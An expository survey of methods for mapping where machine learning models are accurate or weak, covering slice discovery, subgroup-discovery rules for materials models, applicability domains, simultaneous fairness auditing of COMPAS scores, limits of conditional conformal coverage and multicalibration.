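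CB-SLICE also separates two kinds of failure that need different remedies. In the first, the model gets a concept wrong, such as mistaking the digit 3 for a 2, and needs more varied examples of that digit. In the second, it gets every concept right but predicts the wrong class because the combination of concepts is rare, so it needs more examples of that combination. In the face data, for example, blond men without big noses made up about 1.5% of the men, while the equivalent group made up about 22% of the women. To use CB-SLICE, a developer needs concept labels and has to train a concept bottleneck model, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the model already in use.

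### What a planted slice can prove about other errors

Experimenters know the correct answer for a planted slice, so they can use it to test whether a method finds a weakness of that kind, size and cause. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to other weaknesses, because scores depend heavily on which weakness they plant. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Domino had a precision-at-10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds and between 0.24 and 0.27 on NICO++, a dataset with more varied combinations of objects and settings.

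Scores can differ even for the same planted slice. On an ordinary network for Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for Domino, about half of what Zhang and colleagues reported. The choice of validation images may be one reason. Land birds rarely appear in front of water in the training data, but the official validation set removes this correlation between bird and background. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, so birds on mismatched backgrounds stayed rare. This is closer to the situation of a developer who has only in-distribution data and does not know which cases to look for.

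Planted slices also come from attributes that someone has already recorded, such as a subclass in ImageNet or hair colour in CelebA. A real weakness may have no label or short name, and it may involve several attributes at once. The dataset of real detector errors avoids the artificial causes, but for every object outside the experts' slices, the researchers replaced the detector's prediction with the right answer. This removed any unknown errors, so the test cannot show whether a method would find them. Konforti and colleagues could judge clusters that matched no planted slice only by looking at examples.

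A developer can test such a cluster the way Johnson and colleagues tested hypotheses, by writing a description of it and measuring accuracy on new images that fit the description. A large drop in accuracy confirms a weak slice that nobody planted. Proving that no others exist is much harder. The method can only find errors that occur in the images it searches, as Wang and colleagues point out, and it may miss some of those. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has one weak slice of the kind in Domino's benchmark. If Domino finds 36% of such slices and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.5) = 39%.

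## Rules that mark where a materials model is accurate

Slice discovery looks for groups of cases that a model gets wrong, but a materials scientist often needs to know where a model is accurate. Someone who screens thousands of candidate compounds can choose which ones to examine next, so a model that is accurate for only some of them is still useful if its user knows which. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, searched for regions where a model is accurate and wrote each one as a short rule. Chemists call the stated region where a model is reliable its applicability domain.

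### Three models with nearly the same average error

The dataset came from a public competition and has 3,000 candidates for transparent conducting oxides, which conduct electricity but let visible light through and are useful in touch screens and solar cells. The compounds consist of oxygen and a mixture of aluminium, gallium and indium. The task is to predict formation energy, which measures how stable an arrangement of atoms is. The same mixture can crystallise in several arrangements, and a screening model has to identify the one with the lowest energy.

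The three models use the same kind of regression but differ in how they turn a crystal into numbers. MBTR (many-body tensor representation) records which elements are present and the distances between pairs of atoms. SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions) describes the density of neighbours within a fixed distance of each atom. The n-gram model, adapted from language processing, counts chains of up to four bonded atoms.

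Sutton and colleagues fitted the models to 2,400 materials and tested them on the other 600, which were a random part of the same dataset and therefore all in-distribution. The average errors were 14.2, 14.1 and 14.7 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom, which are too close to choose between the models.

### How subgroup discovery finds a rule

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining technique that searches for simply described groups in which some quantity, here the model's error, is unusual. A rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition compares one property of the crystal with a limit. The properties are simple, such as the edge lengths and angles of the unit cell (the block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal), so a chemist can understand a rule and construct new materials that satisfy it. The models' own inputs would be hard to read because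 there are between 472 and 1,400 per material.

The search maximises a product of two terms:

impact = (s/k) × (average error on all k materials − average error on the s materials that match the rule)

Suppose there are 500 materials with an average error of 14. The table compares three invented rules:

| Materials that match | Average error on them | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.60 |
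| 220 | 8 | 0.44 × 6 = 2.64 |
| 475 | 13 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

The product is higher for the middle rule than for a tiny region with excellent predictions or a huge one with hardly any improvement. An exponent can shift the balance between region size and error. For the main results, Sutton and colleagues divided each error by the magnitude of the true energy before applying the formula. Absolute errors correlate with formation energy, so using them would have shifted the rules for all models towards the same materials.

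The full procedure has five steps:

1. Cluster the values of each property to obtain candidate limits. This gave 312 possible conditions.
2. Divide the 600 test materials into six parts of 100. Set one part aside and search on the other 500.
3. Start with short rules and add conditions. Abandon a rule if no longer version of it could beat the best rule so far.
4. Measure the model's error on those of the 100 held-out materials that match the winning rule.
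5. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and report the rule that wins most often.

To decide when to abandon a rule, the program calculates the highest impact the rule could reach if further conditions removed exactly the materials with above-average errors. For example, if a rule matches 100 of the 500 materials and 60 of them have below-average errors with a mean of 6, adding conditions cannot raise its impact above 0.12 × 8 = 0.96. Having already found a rule with an impact of 2.64, the program can skip this one and all its extensions without missing the best rule. In a supplement, Sutton and colleagues report that the search took 11 seconds, compared with about ten minutes to fit one of the models.

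### How much accuracy the rules gained

The table gives errors in meV per metal atom. The errors inside the domains come from held-out materials, and the errors outside them are approximate values calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Average error, all | Share in domain | Average error inside | Average error outside | Large errors, all | Large errors, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
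| MBTR | 14.2 | 44% | 7.6 | about 19 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 78% | 11.7 | about 23 | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 52% | 10.2 | about 20 | 16.2% | 10.8% |

An error is large if it exceeds 24.9, half the average energy gap between the two most stable arrangements of a mixture. Two errors of this size in opposite directions could make the model rank the arrangements in the wrong order.

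MBTR's domain contains crystals with at least 50 atoms in the unit cell, an angle of at most 98.83° between the two longest edges, and an average distance of at most 2.06 ångströms between aluminium atoms and neighbouring oxygen atoms. SOAP's rule restricts only the shape of the unit cell. The longest edge must be at most 3.87 times the shortest, and two angles have limits close to 90°. The n-gram rule limits one edge, one angle, and the distances from aluminium and gallium to oxygen.

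MBTR gained the most, but its 1.7% share of large errors comes from very few materials. Each held-out part had about 44 materials in the domain. If four parts contributed to the average, there were about 176 materials in total, and three of them had large errors. With so small a count, the true share could plausibly be as high as 5%, still well below 12.8%.

A model's errors can also be smaller in a region simply because the energies there vary less. Sutton and colleagues checked for this by comparing the errors with the spread of the true energies. Their figures imply that the spread was about a quarter smaller in MBTR's domain, while the error fell by 46%. In SOAP's domain, the spread was about a tenth smaller and the error fell by 17%, so less variation may explain a good part of SOAP's gain.

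The search returns the best rule it can find, even if that rule is of little use. Sutton and colleagues included a fourth model that used only a material's composition, not its structure. Its average error was 65.5 overall and 60.2 inside the domain its rule marked.

SOAP's rule helped identify a fault. The model ignored atoms more than 10 ångströms away, but the longest unit cells measured about 24 ångströms, so it may have described long, thin cells badly. When the researchers extended the range to 20 ångströms, the rule still included a condition on the ratio of the cell's edges. At 30 ångströms that condition disappeared, as expected if the short range had caused the problem, but a minimum length for the shortest edge replaced it.

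Training a model only on materials in its domain lowered the error by 1.5 for MBTR and 1.0 for SOAP but raised it by 0.1 for the n-gram model, because training on materials outside a domain can still improve predictions inside it. *Universal machine learning aided synthesis approach of two-dimensional perovskites* uses subgroup discovery to choose which part of a dataset to train on. The n-gram result is a reason to compare such a model with one trained on the whole dataset.

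### How different the three domains are

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the rules describe substantially different sets of materials. The overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, is 0.57 between MBTR and SOAP, 0.61 between n-gram and SOAP, and 0.66 between n-gram and MBTR.

The sizes of the domains limit how high these figures can be. MBTR's domain holds 44% of the materials and SOAP's holds 78%, so the similarity would be 0.44/0.78 = 0.56 if the smaller domain lay entirely within the larger one. The measured similarity is 0.57, so practically every material in MBTR's domain is also in SOAP's. The two rules use mostly different properties, but the regions they select differ mainly in size.

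Two results in the supplement also weaken the contrast. When Sutton and colleagues changed the weight on size, they found a SOAP domain that matched MBTR's in both size and error. When they searched with absolute errors, the program returned the same four conditions for MBTR and SOAP in most of the six runs. The resulting domains held about 65% of the materials, with average errors of 8.9 for MBTR and 8.6 for SOAP. The evidence that each model has a large region of better accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that these regions differ between models.

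### Turning the search towards bad regions

The same kind of rule can describe where a model does badly. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder for this purpose. They illustrate it with a model that predicts income from census data:

| Slice | People | Average log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
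| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Professional specialties | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Log loss is zero for perfect predictions and grows as the model gives the true answer a lower probability. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.69. The effect size compares a slice with everyone outside it:

φ = √2 × (L_S − L_rest) / √(σ_S² + σ_rest²)

where L is the average loss and σ² the variance of the individual losses. Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size. The comparison group for men is women, on whom the model does particularly well, with a loss of 0.22.

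Slice Finder reports slices whose effect size exceeds a user-set threshold and whose extra loss is statistically significant after correcting for the number of slices tried. It lists rules with the fewest conditions first and omits a rule if a shorter version already qualifies. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this omission can hide the worst slices. For example, if "men" qualifies, "men with a doctorate" never appears, however badly the model does on them.

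SliceLine instead gives every slice a score:

score = α(e_S/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1)

Here e_S is the average error in the slice, e the average error overall, n the number of cases and |S| the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small size. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 cases. It is wrong on 15% of a large slice of 4,000 cases and on 40% of a small slice of 200. With α = 0.95, the scores are

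large: 0.95 × (1.5 − 1) − 0.05 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.475 − 0.075 = 0.40

small: 0.95 × (4 − 1) − 0.05 × (50 − 1) = 2.85 − 2.45 = 0.40

The two slices tie, so a slight change in α decides which one the user sees first:

| Slice | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 cases, 15% wrong | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 200 cases, 40% wrong | −2.20 | 0.40 | 2.48 |

SliceLine cannot produce a positive score at α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as the balanced setting. No slice can contain more errors than the whole dataset, so e_S/e is never larger than n/|S|, and with equal weights the penalty is always at least as large as the reward. SliceLine reports only slices with scores above zero, so it would return an empty list at this setting. Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly used α = 0.95 in their experiments.

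Adding a condition to a rule can only remove cases and errors. Much like the materials search, SliceLine uses this fact to calculate the highest score that longer rules could reach, so it finds the true top slices without checking every combination. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 cases. The search never took more than 68 seconds on the census data. Datasets with strongly correlated columns were harder to search, so Sagadeeva and Boehm limited their rules to three or four conditions. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos independently repeated the experiments, and their results agreed with the originals.

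*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to images that come with attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. If images come without attributes, a user can first cluster them or have another model label their attributes.

A model may still be unreliable outside the ten worst slices that SliceLine lists, because a case there may belong to the eleventh-worst slice or to a weak group smaller than the minimum size. Sutton and colleagues measured the error inside their good regions on held-out materials, and someone who wants to rely on the model outside SliceLine's slices would also have to measure its error there on held-out data.

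### Applicability domains in chemical regulation

Regulators had asked for a stated domain long before these searches. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts what a chemical will do from its structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five kinds of information that should accompany such a model when a regulator considers it. The third, listed in *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, is "a defined domain of applicability". According to the notes, these models simplify, so each can give reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, physicochemical properties and mechanisms of action. The OECD (2023) kept this item in the model checklist published with its assessment framework.

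In its 2004 notes, the OECD did not prescribe a method and recommended further work on one. Many methods assume that a model is reliable near its training data. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Todeschini, Consonni and colleagues, 2012) states that reliable predictions are generally limited to chemicals structurally similar to the training compounds. Structural similarity covers only part of what the OECD's notes list, since two chemicals with similar structures can act through different mechanisms.

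There are several ways to define "near". The simplest draws a convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging boundary around all training points. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that if the training points form a ring, the hull includes the empty middle. Distance to the nearest training point avoids this but treats a point beside one stray example like a point in a dense cluster. They therefore use density:

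1. Put all features on a common scale and place a small bump over each training point. The sum of the bumps at any position is the density there.
2. For a new material x, calculate d = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any training point). If the two densities are 0.2 and 0.8, d is 0.75. Beyond the reach of every bump, d is 1.
3. Repeatedly hold out part of the data, including whole clusters unlike the rest, and record d and the model's error for each held-out material.
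4. Choose the cutoff for d that best separates acceptable errors from unacceptable ones.

A density domain can consist of several separate areas of any shape. Schultz and colleagues criticise methods that find a single connected region, because those methods exclude other areas where the model would also do well.

### Whether distance from the training data tracked error

Schultz and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset. They counted a prediction as acceptable if its error was below the average deviation of the true values from their mean, so a model had to do only slightly better than always guessing the average. Errors generally rose with d. When the researchers grouped predictions by d, a cutoff on d perfectly separated the acceptable groups from the rest in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, they chose each cutoff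 using the same groups they tested it on, which they acknowledge can overfit.

For individual predictions, 18 of the 20 combinations had an F1 score above 0.7, but these scores overstate how well the cutoffs work, because in seven of the 20 the best cutoff accepted practically every prediction. With a random forest on superconductors, for example, 62% of predictions were acceptable, so accepting everything gives a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 score of 0.77, the same as the reported figures.

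The held-out clusters were deliberately unlike the training data, so most of this evidence concerns OOD inputs. Another test is more relevant to which ID predictions are good. Schultz and colleagues kept the artificial data and a random forest but tightened the standard for an acceptable error. At a quarter of the original limit, 97% of the accepted predictions met the standard, but at a hundredth, only 19% did. Distance was much more useful for avoiding bad predictions than for finding excellent ones, although 19% may still be better than chance because few predictions of any kind were that accurate.

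Materials scientists have since used the method. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) supplies cutoffs for models of 33 properties. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses it as a safeguard in a search for materials whose electrons are unusually easy or hard to remove.

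*Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials* (2026) examined models that predict a material's energy and the forces on its atoms. It found that distance from the reference data was linked more consistently to errors in force and stress than to errors in formation energy. Among 7,599 structures, the quarter farthest from the reference data had a median force error 1.59 to 2.49 times that of the nearest quarter, depending on the model, and a median stress error 2.32 to 3.94 times as high. Sutton and colleagues studied formation energy, so a distance check might have helped them less than it would help someone predicting forces, although their models and materials were different.

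A model's own uncertainty estimate can also define the domain. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) does this for molecules that bind heavy radioactive metals, and most of the largest errors fell outside the domain. But in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026), the rank correlation between atomic models' uncertainty estimates and their true errors on unfamiliar datasets ranged from below zero to 0.76. A domain based on such estimates needs checking on each new kind of material.

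### What short rules miss

A rule that joins limits with "and" describes a single box. If a model were accurate for crystals rich in aluminium and for crystals rich in indium, but not for mixtures of the two, no single such rule could include both accurate regions and exclude the mixtures. The box's sides are also parallel to the axes, so a rule can express a relation between two properties only if someone has added that relation to the table. SOAP's rule could use the ratio of the longest edge to the shortest because Sutton and colleagues had supplied it.

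The model can still be inaccurate in parts of the domain. In SOAP's domain, 9.0% of the errors were large, and the rule does not identify which materials had them. A second search inside the domain might find these materials, but each held-out part had only about 78 materials from the domain, of which about seven had large errors.

Most of the limits are also one-sided. A crystal with zinc in place of some of the gallium could satisfy all three of MBTR's conditions, although no training material contained zinc. So could a crystal with a unit cell far larger than any in the dataset. The measured error of 7.6 applies only to new materials from the same distribution, so a user who designs candidates to fit the rule also needs to check how far those candidates are from the training data.

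A rule's conditions are a weak guide to why a model succeeds, because the properties of a crystal depend on one another and different rules can select nearly the same materials. The supplement shows that the search selected MBTR's exact rule in only three of the six runs. Of the other three rules, one had a slightly different limit on the angle, one omitted the aluminium-oxygen distance, and one replaced the number of atoms with two conditions on the edges. To find out whether the number of atoms matters to MBTR, a researcher would have to vary it while holding the other properties fixed, or change the model and search again, as Sutton and colleagues did with SOAP's range.

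## Auditing many groups at once and what can be guaranteed about each

A program that searches thousands of rules will find some that look accurate by luck. Sutton and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the chosen rule's error on materials the search had not used. An auditor often has to judge many groups instead of one. For example, a court that uses a risk score may need to know how well it works for every combination of race, sex and age. Cherian and Candès (2024) developed a method for this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. It limits how often the auditor's conclusions are wrong across all the groups together.

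The method needs only a model's predictions and the true outcomes for held-out cases. It measures the disparity of each group G:

ε(G) = (average of L in G) − θ

L is a score for each prediction, such as 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The target θ is either a fixed number or the average of L over all cases. If θ is that average and a model is wrong on 18% of a group and 10% of all cases, the group's disparity is 0.08.

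### Certificates and flags

The auditor chooses a limit for the disparity, say 0.05, then certifies a group if the data show clearly enough that it is within the limit and flags it if they show that it exceeds the limit. Many groups have too few cases for the auditor to do either, so a model may be unreliable on a group that wasn't flagged.

| | Certifying a group | Flagging a group |
|---|---|---|
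| Conclusion | disparity is below the limit | disparity is above the limit |
| Hypothesis the data must contradict | it is at or above the limit | it is at or below the limit |
| Guarantee at the 10% level | at most a 10% chance of any false certificate | on average, at most 10% of the flags are false |

The guarantee for certificates is stricter because a false certificate leads people to rely on a model where it fails. Statisticians call the chance of even one false certificate the family-wise error rate, and the average share of false flags the false discovery rate. If an auditor issues 20 certificates and 20 flags, there is at least a 90% chance that all the certificates are right, while about two of the flags may be wrong.

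To flag groups, the method first computes a p-value for each one, which is the probability of seeing a disparity at least that large by chance if the true disparity were exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and a group's observed disparity is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.03. The disparity is then (0.13 − 0.05)/0.03 = 2.67 standard errors above the limit, which gives a p-value of 0.0038. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k groups. With 48 groups and α = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.0021 for the smallest p-value, 0.0042 for the next and so on. The procedure would therefore flag the group in the example if at least one other group had a smaller p-value.

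### How the bootstrap sets the margin

For certificates, the auditor needs a margin of error that allows for luck in all the groups at once. Cherian and Candès obtain it with the bootstrap, which imitates the luck of collecting a sample by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand. For a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate each group's observed disparity ε̂(G) and its share P(G) of the held-out cases.
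2. Draw as many cases as there are, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Recalculate the disparity ε\*(G) and the share P\*(G).
3. For each group, calculate P(G) · P\*(G) · [ε\*(G) − ε̂(G)] / s(G), where s(G) is a scaling factor. Keep the largest value over all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times. Sort the results and take the value t\* that 95% of them do not exceed.
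5. Report ε̂(G) − t\* · s(G)/P(G)² as the lower bound for each group.

Because t\* comes from the largest value over all groups, all the bounds hold at once in about 95% of audits. Two groups with mostly the same members tend to have sampling errors in the same direction, and the resampling accounts for this. A correction that treats each group separately gives wider margins than necessary because it ignores the overlap.

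The scaling factor keeps the margins usable for smaller groups. Without it, the margin is proportional to 1/P(G)², so a group with 4% of the data has a margin 81 times as wide as a group with 36%. With the recommended setting, the margin is proportional to 1/√P(G) for groups above a chosen minimum share, so the smaller group's margin is only three times as wide. Below that minimum (1% in the paper's examples), the margin is again proportional to 1/P(G)², so halving a group's share makes its margin four times as wide.

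In one test, the researchers audited 90% prediction intervals whose width adapted to the input, using artificial data with one input between 0 and 5. They divided this range into 1,275 overlapping stretches. They could state with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every stretch of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every stretch of length 2. The researchers could therefore rule out very poor coverage in any stretch of these lengths, but they could not confirm 90% coverage in each one.

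The guarantee is exact only for very large samples. In a simulation with a target of 90%, the bounds held for all groups in 81% of trials with 200 held-out cases and in 88% with 1,600. The 19% failure rate with 200 cases is almost double the stated 10%, although Cherian and Candès describe the gap at small sample sizes as minimal. Small audits also miss most good groups. With 100 cases, the bounds identified 15% of the stretches where the error was truly below the limit, compared with 74% with 1,600.

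### An audit of recidivism predictions

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and two-year outcomes of several thousand people. It reported that the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend that had been rated high risk, was higher for African-American than for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program was fair by another measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people rated high risk that reoffended.

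Cherian and Candès audited 6,781 of these cases for 48 groups defined by race, sex and age (a caption gives 58). They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average and allowed 10% of the flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, it flagged mainly the younger groups, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would not have revealed.

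They then tested Northpointe's claim on the 2,525 African-American and white defendants with a score of 5 or more. With 90% confidence, the positive predictive value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants. They also searched separately for groups whose positive predictive value was at least five points below average, and flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

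Both sides could be right because the two measures depend differently on how common reoffending is. These two invented groups show how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 400 | 150 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 280 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 280/400 = 70% | 100/150 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 120/500 = 24% | 50/800 = 6% |

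A high-risk rating is slightly more reliable in group A, but people in that group who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure before deciding which groups count as weak.

The proof for flags assumes that the target is known in advance, but here the researchers estimated the average false positive rate from the same data. They expect the guarantee to still hold, and a test on income predictions for 89 groups supports this. On average, at most 4.5% of the flags were false, well below the permitted 10%.

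*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies and flags groups using a formula based on the chi-squared distribution instead of the bootstrap, and its method was faster in simulations. Since flagging groups in COMPAS took less than half a second on a laptop, the speedup matters mainly for much larger audits.

### How many cases a certificate needs

A simple calculation shows what it costs to search many groups. Suppose an auditor wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that a model's error rate in one group is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%:

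n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, so 59 cases

With 1,000 groups, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by 1,000, so that the chances of a false certificate add up to no more than 5% over all groups:

n ≥ ln(0.00005)/ln(0.95) = 193.1, so 194 cases in each group

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a general formula for held-out data that also allows for errors. The bound is the highest error rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would still occur with the permitted probability. A single error raises the requirement considerably:

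| Errors observed | One group fixed in advance | Each of 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 194 |
| 1 | 93 | 245 |

The number of cases an auditor has to collect depends more on the size of the groups than on how many there are. Going from 1,000 groups to a million raises the number of error-free cases needed from each group from 194 to 328. But if a group makes up 1% of the population, the auditor has to collect about 19,400 cases to get 194 from it.

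These figures are also minimums, because they are enough only if the sample contains no errors. Even a good model often makes some. If its true error rate in a group is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors is 55% in 59 cases and 14% in 194. An auditor who wants a good chance of certifying such a group needs more cases, so that the test can allow a few errors.

The requirement of 59 cases applies only if the auditor chose the group before looking at the test data. Suppose a program searches 1,000 groups with 59 cases each, and the true error rate is 5% in all of them. About 48 groups would show no errors by luck, and the program would present them as the best regions even though none would deserve a certificate.

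A Bonferroni correction solves this problem if the auditor can list all the groups in advance, but that is impossible for clusters or rules that a program builds from the data. Cherian and Candès recommend then splitting the held-out data, using one part to find promising groups and the other to test them. If the search yields one group, 59 fresh error-free cases are enough, however many groups the program tried. If it yields ten, each needs 104 such cases.

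Resampling a group without errors never produces an error, so a bootstrap margin based on the group's own variation would be misleadingly close to zero. The recommended setting avoids this by using the variation in the whole dataset. For a small group with few errors, the binomial calculation is still safer because it holds at any sample size.

### Why no method can protect every input

Split conformal prediction guarantees that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time only on average over all patients. Shrinking the groups until each patient has a personal guarantee would require the same rate among patients with exactly the same inputs. Vovk proved, adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully guarantee this at every input when the inputs are continuous and nothing is assumed about their distribution.

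The proof compares two possible worlds:

1. Suppose that a method has this guarantee and gives intervals of limited length near some input x.
2. Choose a region around x so small that the training data almost certainly contain no case from it. With 1,000 cases and a region of probability one in a million, the chance that any case falls inside is about 0.1%.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical outside the region. Inside it, the outcomes are spread over an enormous range.
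4. The training data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method gives nearly the same intervals.
5. In the second world, these intervals miss almost every outcome in the region. This contradicts the guarantee, which has to hold in every possible world.

To keep the guarantee, the method must give an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time at almost every input. In classification, each class must appear in the predicted set at least 90% of the time, so with ten classes the sets would contain at least nine on average. The argument requires continuous inputs, where one can always find a smaller region. If an input such as blood group has only a few possible values, each value occurs repeatedly and a method can learn from those cases.

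The same reasoning applies to a map of a classifier's accuracy. No finite test set can rule out a tiny region where the model is always wrong, unless we assume that accuracy changes gradually between similar inputs. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar limits for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input.

One could instead ask for coverage in every group above a minimum size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is possible but requires a much higher overall coverage level. If a method misses at most a share αδ of all cases, it misses at most a share α of any group that makes up a share δ or more of the population. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the overall miss rate has to be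 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, so the user needs 99.5% intervals. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it.

Barber and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better than this simple solution. They call the resulting intervals extremely wide, but how much wider they are depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, 99.5% intervals are only about 43% wider than 95% intervals. For groups of 1%, the intervals would need 99.95% coverage and would be about 78% wider. These increases would be larger if extreme errors were more common. The minimum calibration set also grows, from 19 cases for 95% coverage to 199 for 99.5% and 1,999 for 99.95%.

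The result is so pessimistic because "every group" includes combinations of unrelated patients that nobody would care about. Barber and colleagues therefore consider a restricted family, such as groups of similar patients. Their method calculates a separate margin for each large enough group and gives a new patient the widest margin of any group the patient belongs to. If the margins are 5 for everyone, 6 for women and 4 for people under 35, a 30-year-old woman gets an interval of ±6.

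How well this works depends on the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which its groups can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of two, because they can pick out any subset of two points but cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one. With n calibration cases, the method gives nearly the best intervals of its kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n). For groups that make up at least 10% of the data (δ = 0.1), this expression is about 2 with 1,000 cases and 75 with 100,000, so only very simple families qualify with moderate amounts of data. The proof for Cherian and Candès's audit also assumes a finite VC dimension.

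For a few fixed groups that do not overlap, calibrating each one separately is enough. Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails with a permitted error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, ordinary conformal prediction excluded the true class for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. Separate calibration changed these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. Vovk advises having at least about 100 calibration cases in a typical group.

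### Correcting probabilities group by group

Many models give a probability rather than an interval. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be right within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. A model f is multicalibrated within a tolerance γ if, for every group G in the family and every predicted probability v,

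|E[Y | f(X) = v, X in G] − v| ≤ γ

Here Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With γ = 0.05, if a model gives some of the women in a hospital a 30% risk of death, the death rate among those women must be between 25% and 35%. The requirement excludes groups below a minimum size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can meet the requirement for any family of large groups, and that the corrected model only needs to be slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

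The algorithm corrects an existing model in a loop:

1. Sort the predictions into bins, for example ten.
2. For each group and bin, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency on data set aside for this purpose.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift the predictions in that group and bin to close it.
4. Repeat until no gap is too large.

Suppose a model gives 400 patients the same 30% risk, 100 in each row of the table. The family contains women, men, people over 70 and people under 70:

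| Patients | Observed deaths | Original prediction | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 70 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Women under 70 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Men over 70 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Men under 70 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The correction by sex temporarily makes the predictions worse for women under 70 and men over 70. The loop therefore has to return to earlier groups, but it must eventually stop. Closing a gap g in a cell with a share w of the data lowers the average squared error by w × g². If every correction closes a gap of at least 0.1 in a cell with at least 1% of the data, each lowers the error by at least 0.0001. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the loop can make at most 10,000 corrections. As *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out, the user must save the corrections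 and apply them to each new case in the same order.

Multicalibration makes the probabilities trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, because it cannot separate classes that overlap. It makes a confidence score of 50% or 95% mean the same thing in every group listed in a map of reliable regions, so a user can reject uncertain predictions with a single threshold.

### Whether the correction helps in practice

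Recent results suggest that a separate correction step often helps, but that simpler methods can do as well. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correction generally lowered multicalibration error, although some uncorrected models already had a low error, which left little room for improvement. The paper's algorithm, which does not sort predictions into bins, matched and often beat existing ones.

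*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which ordinary calibration sometimes gave better results across groups than setting data aside for multicalibration. This is probably because data reserved for correction can't be used to train the model. Isotonic regression, which converts scores to probabilities using a step function that never decreases, was one of the methods that did well.

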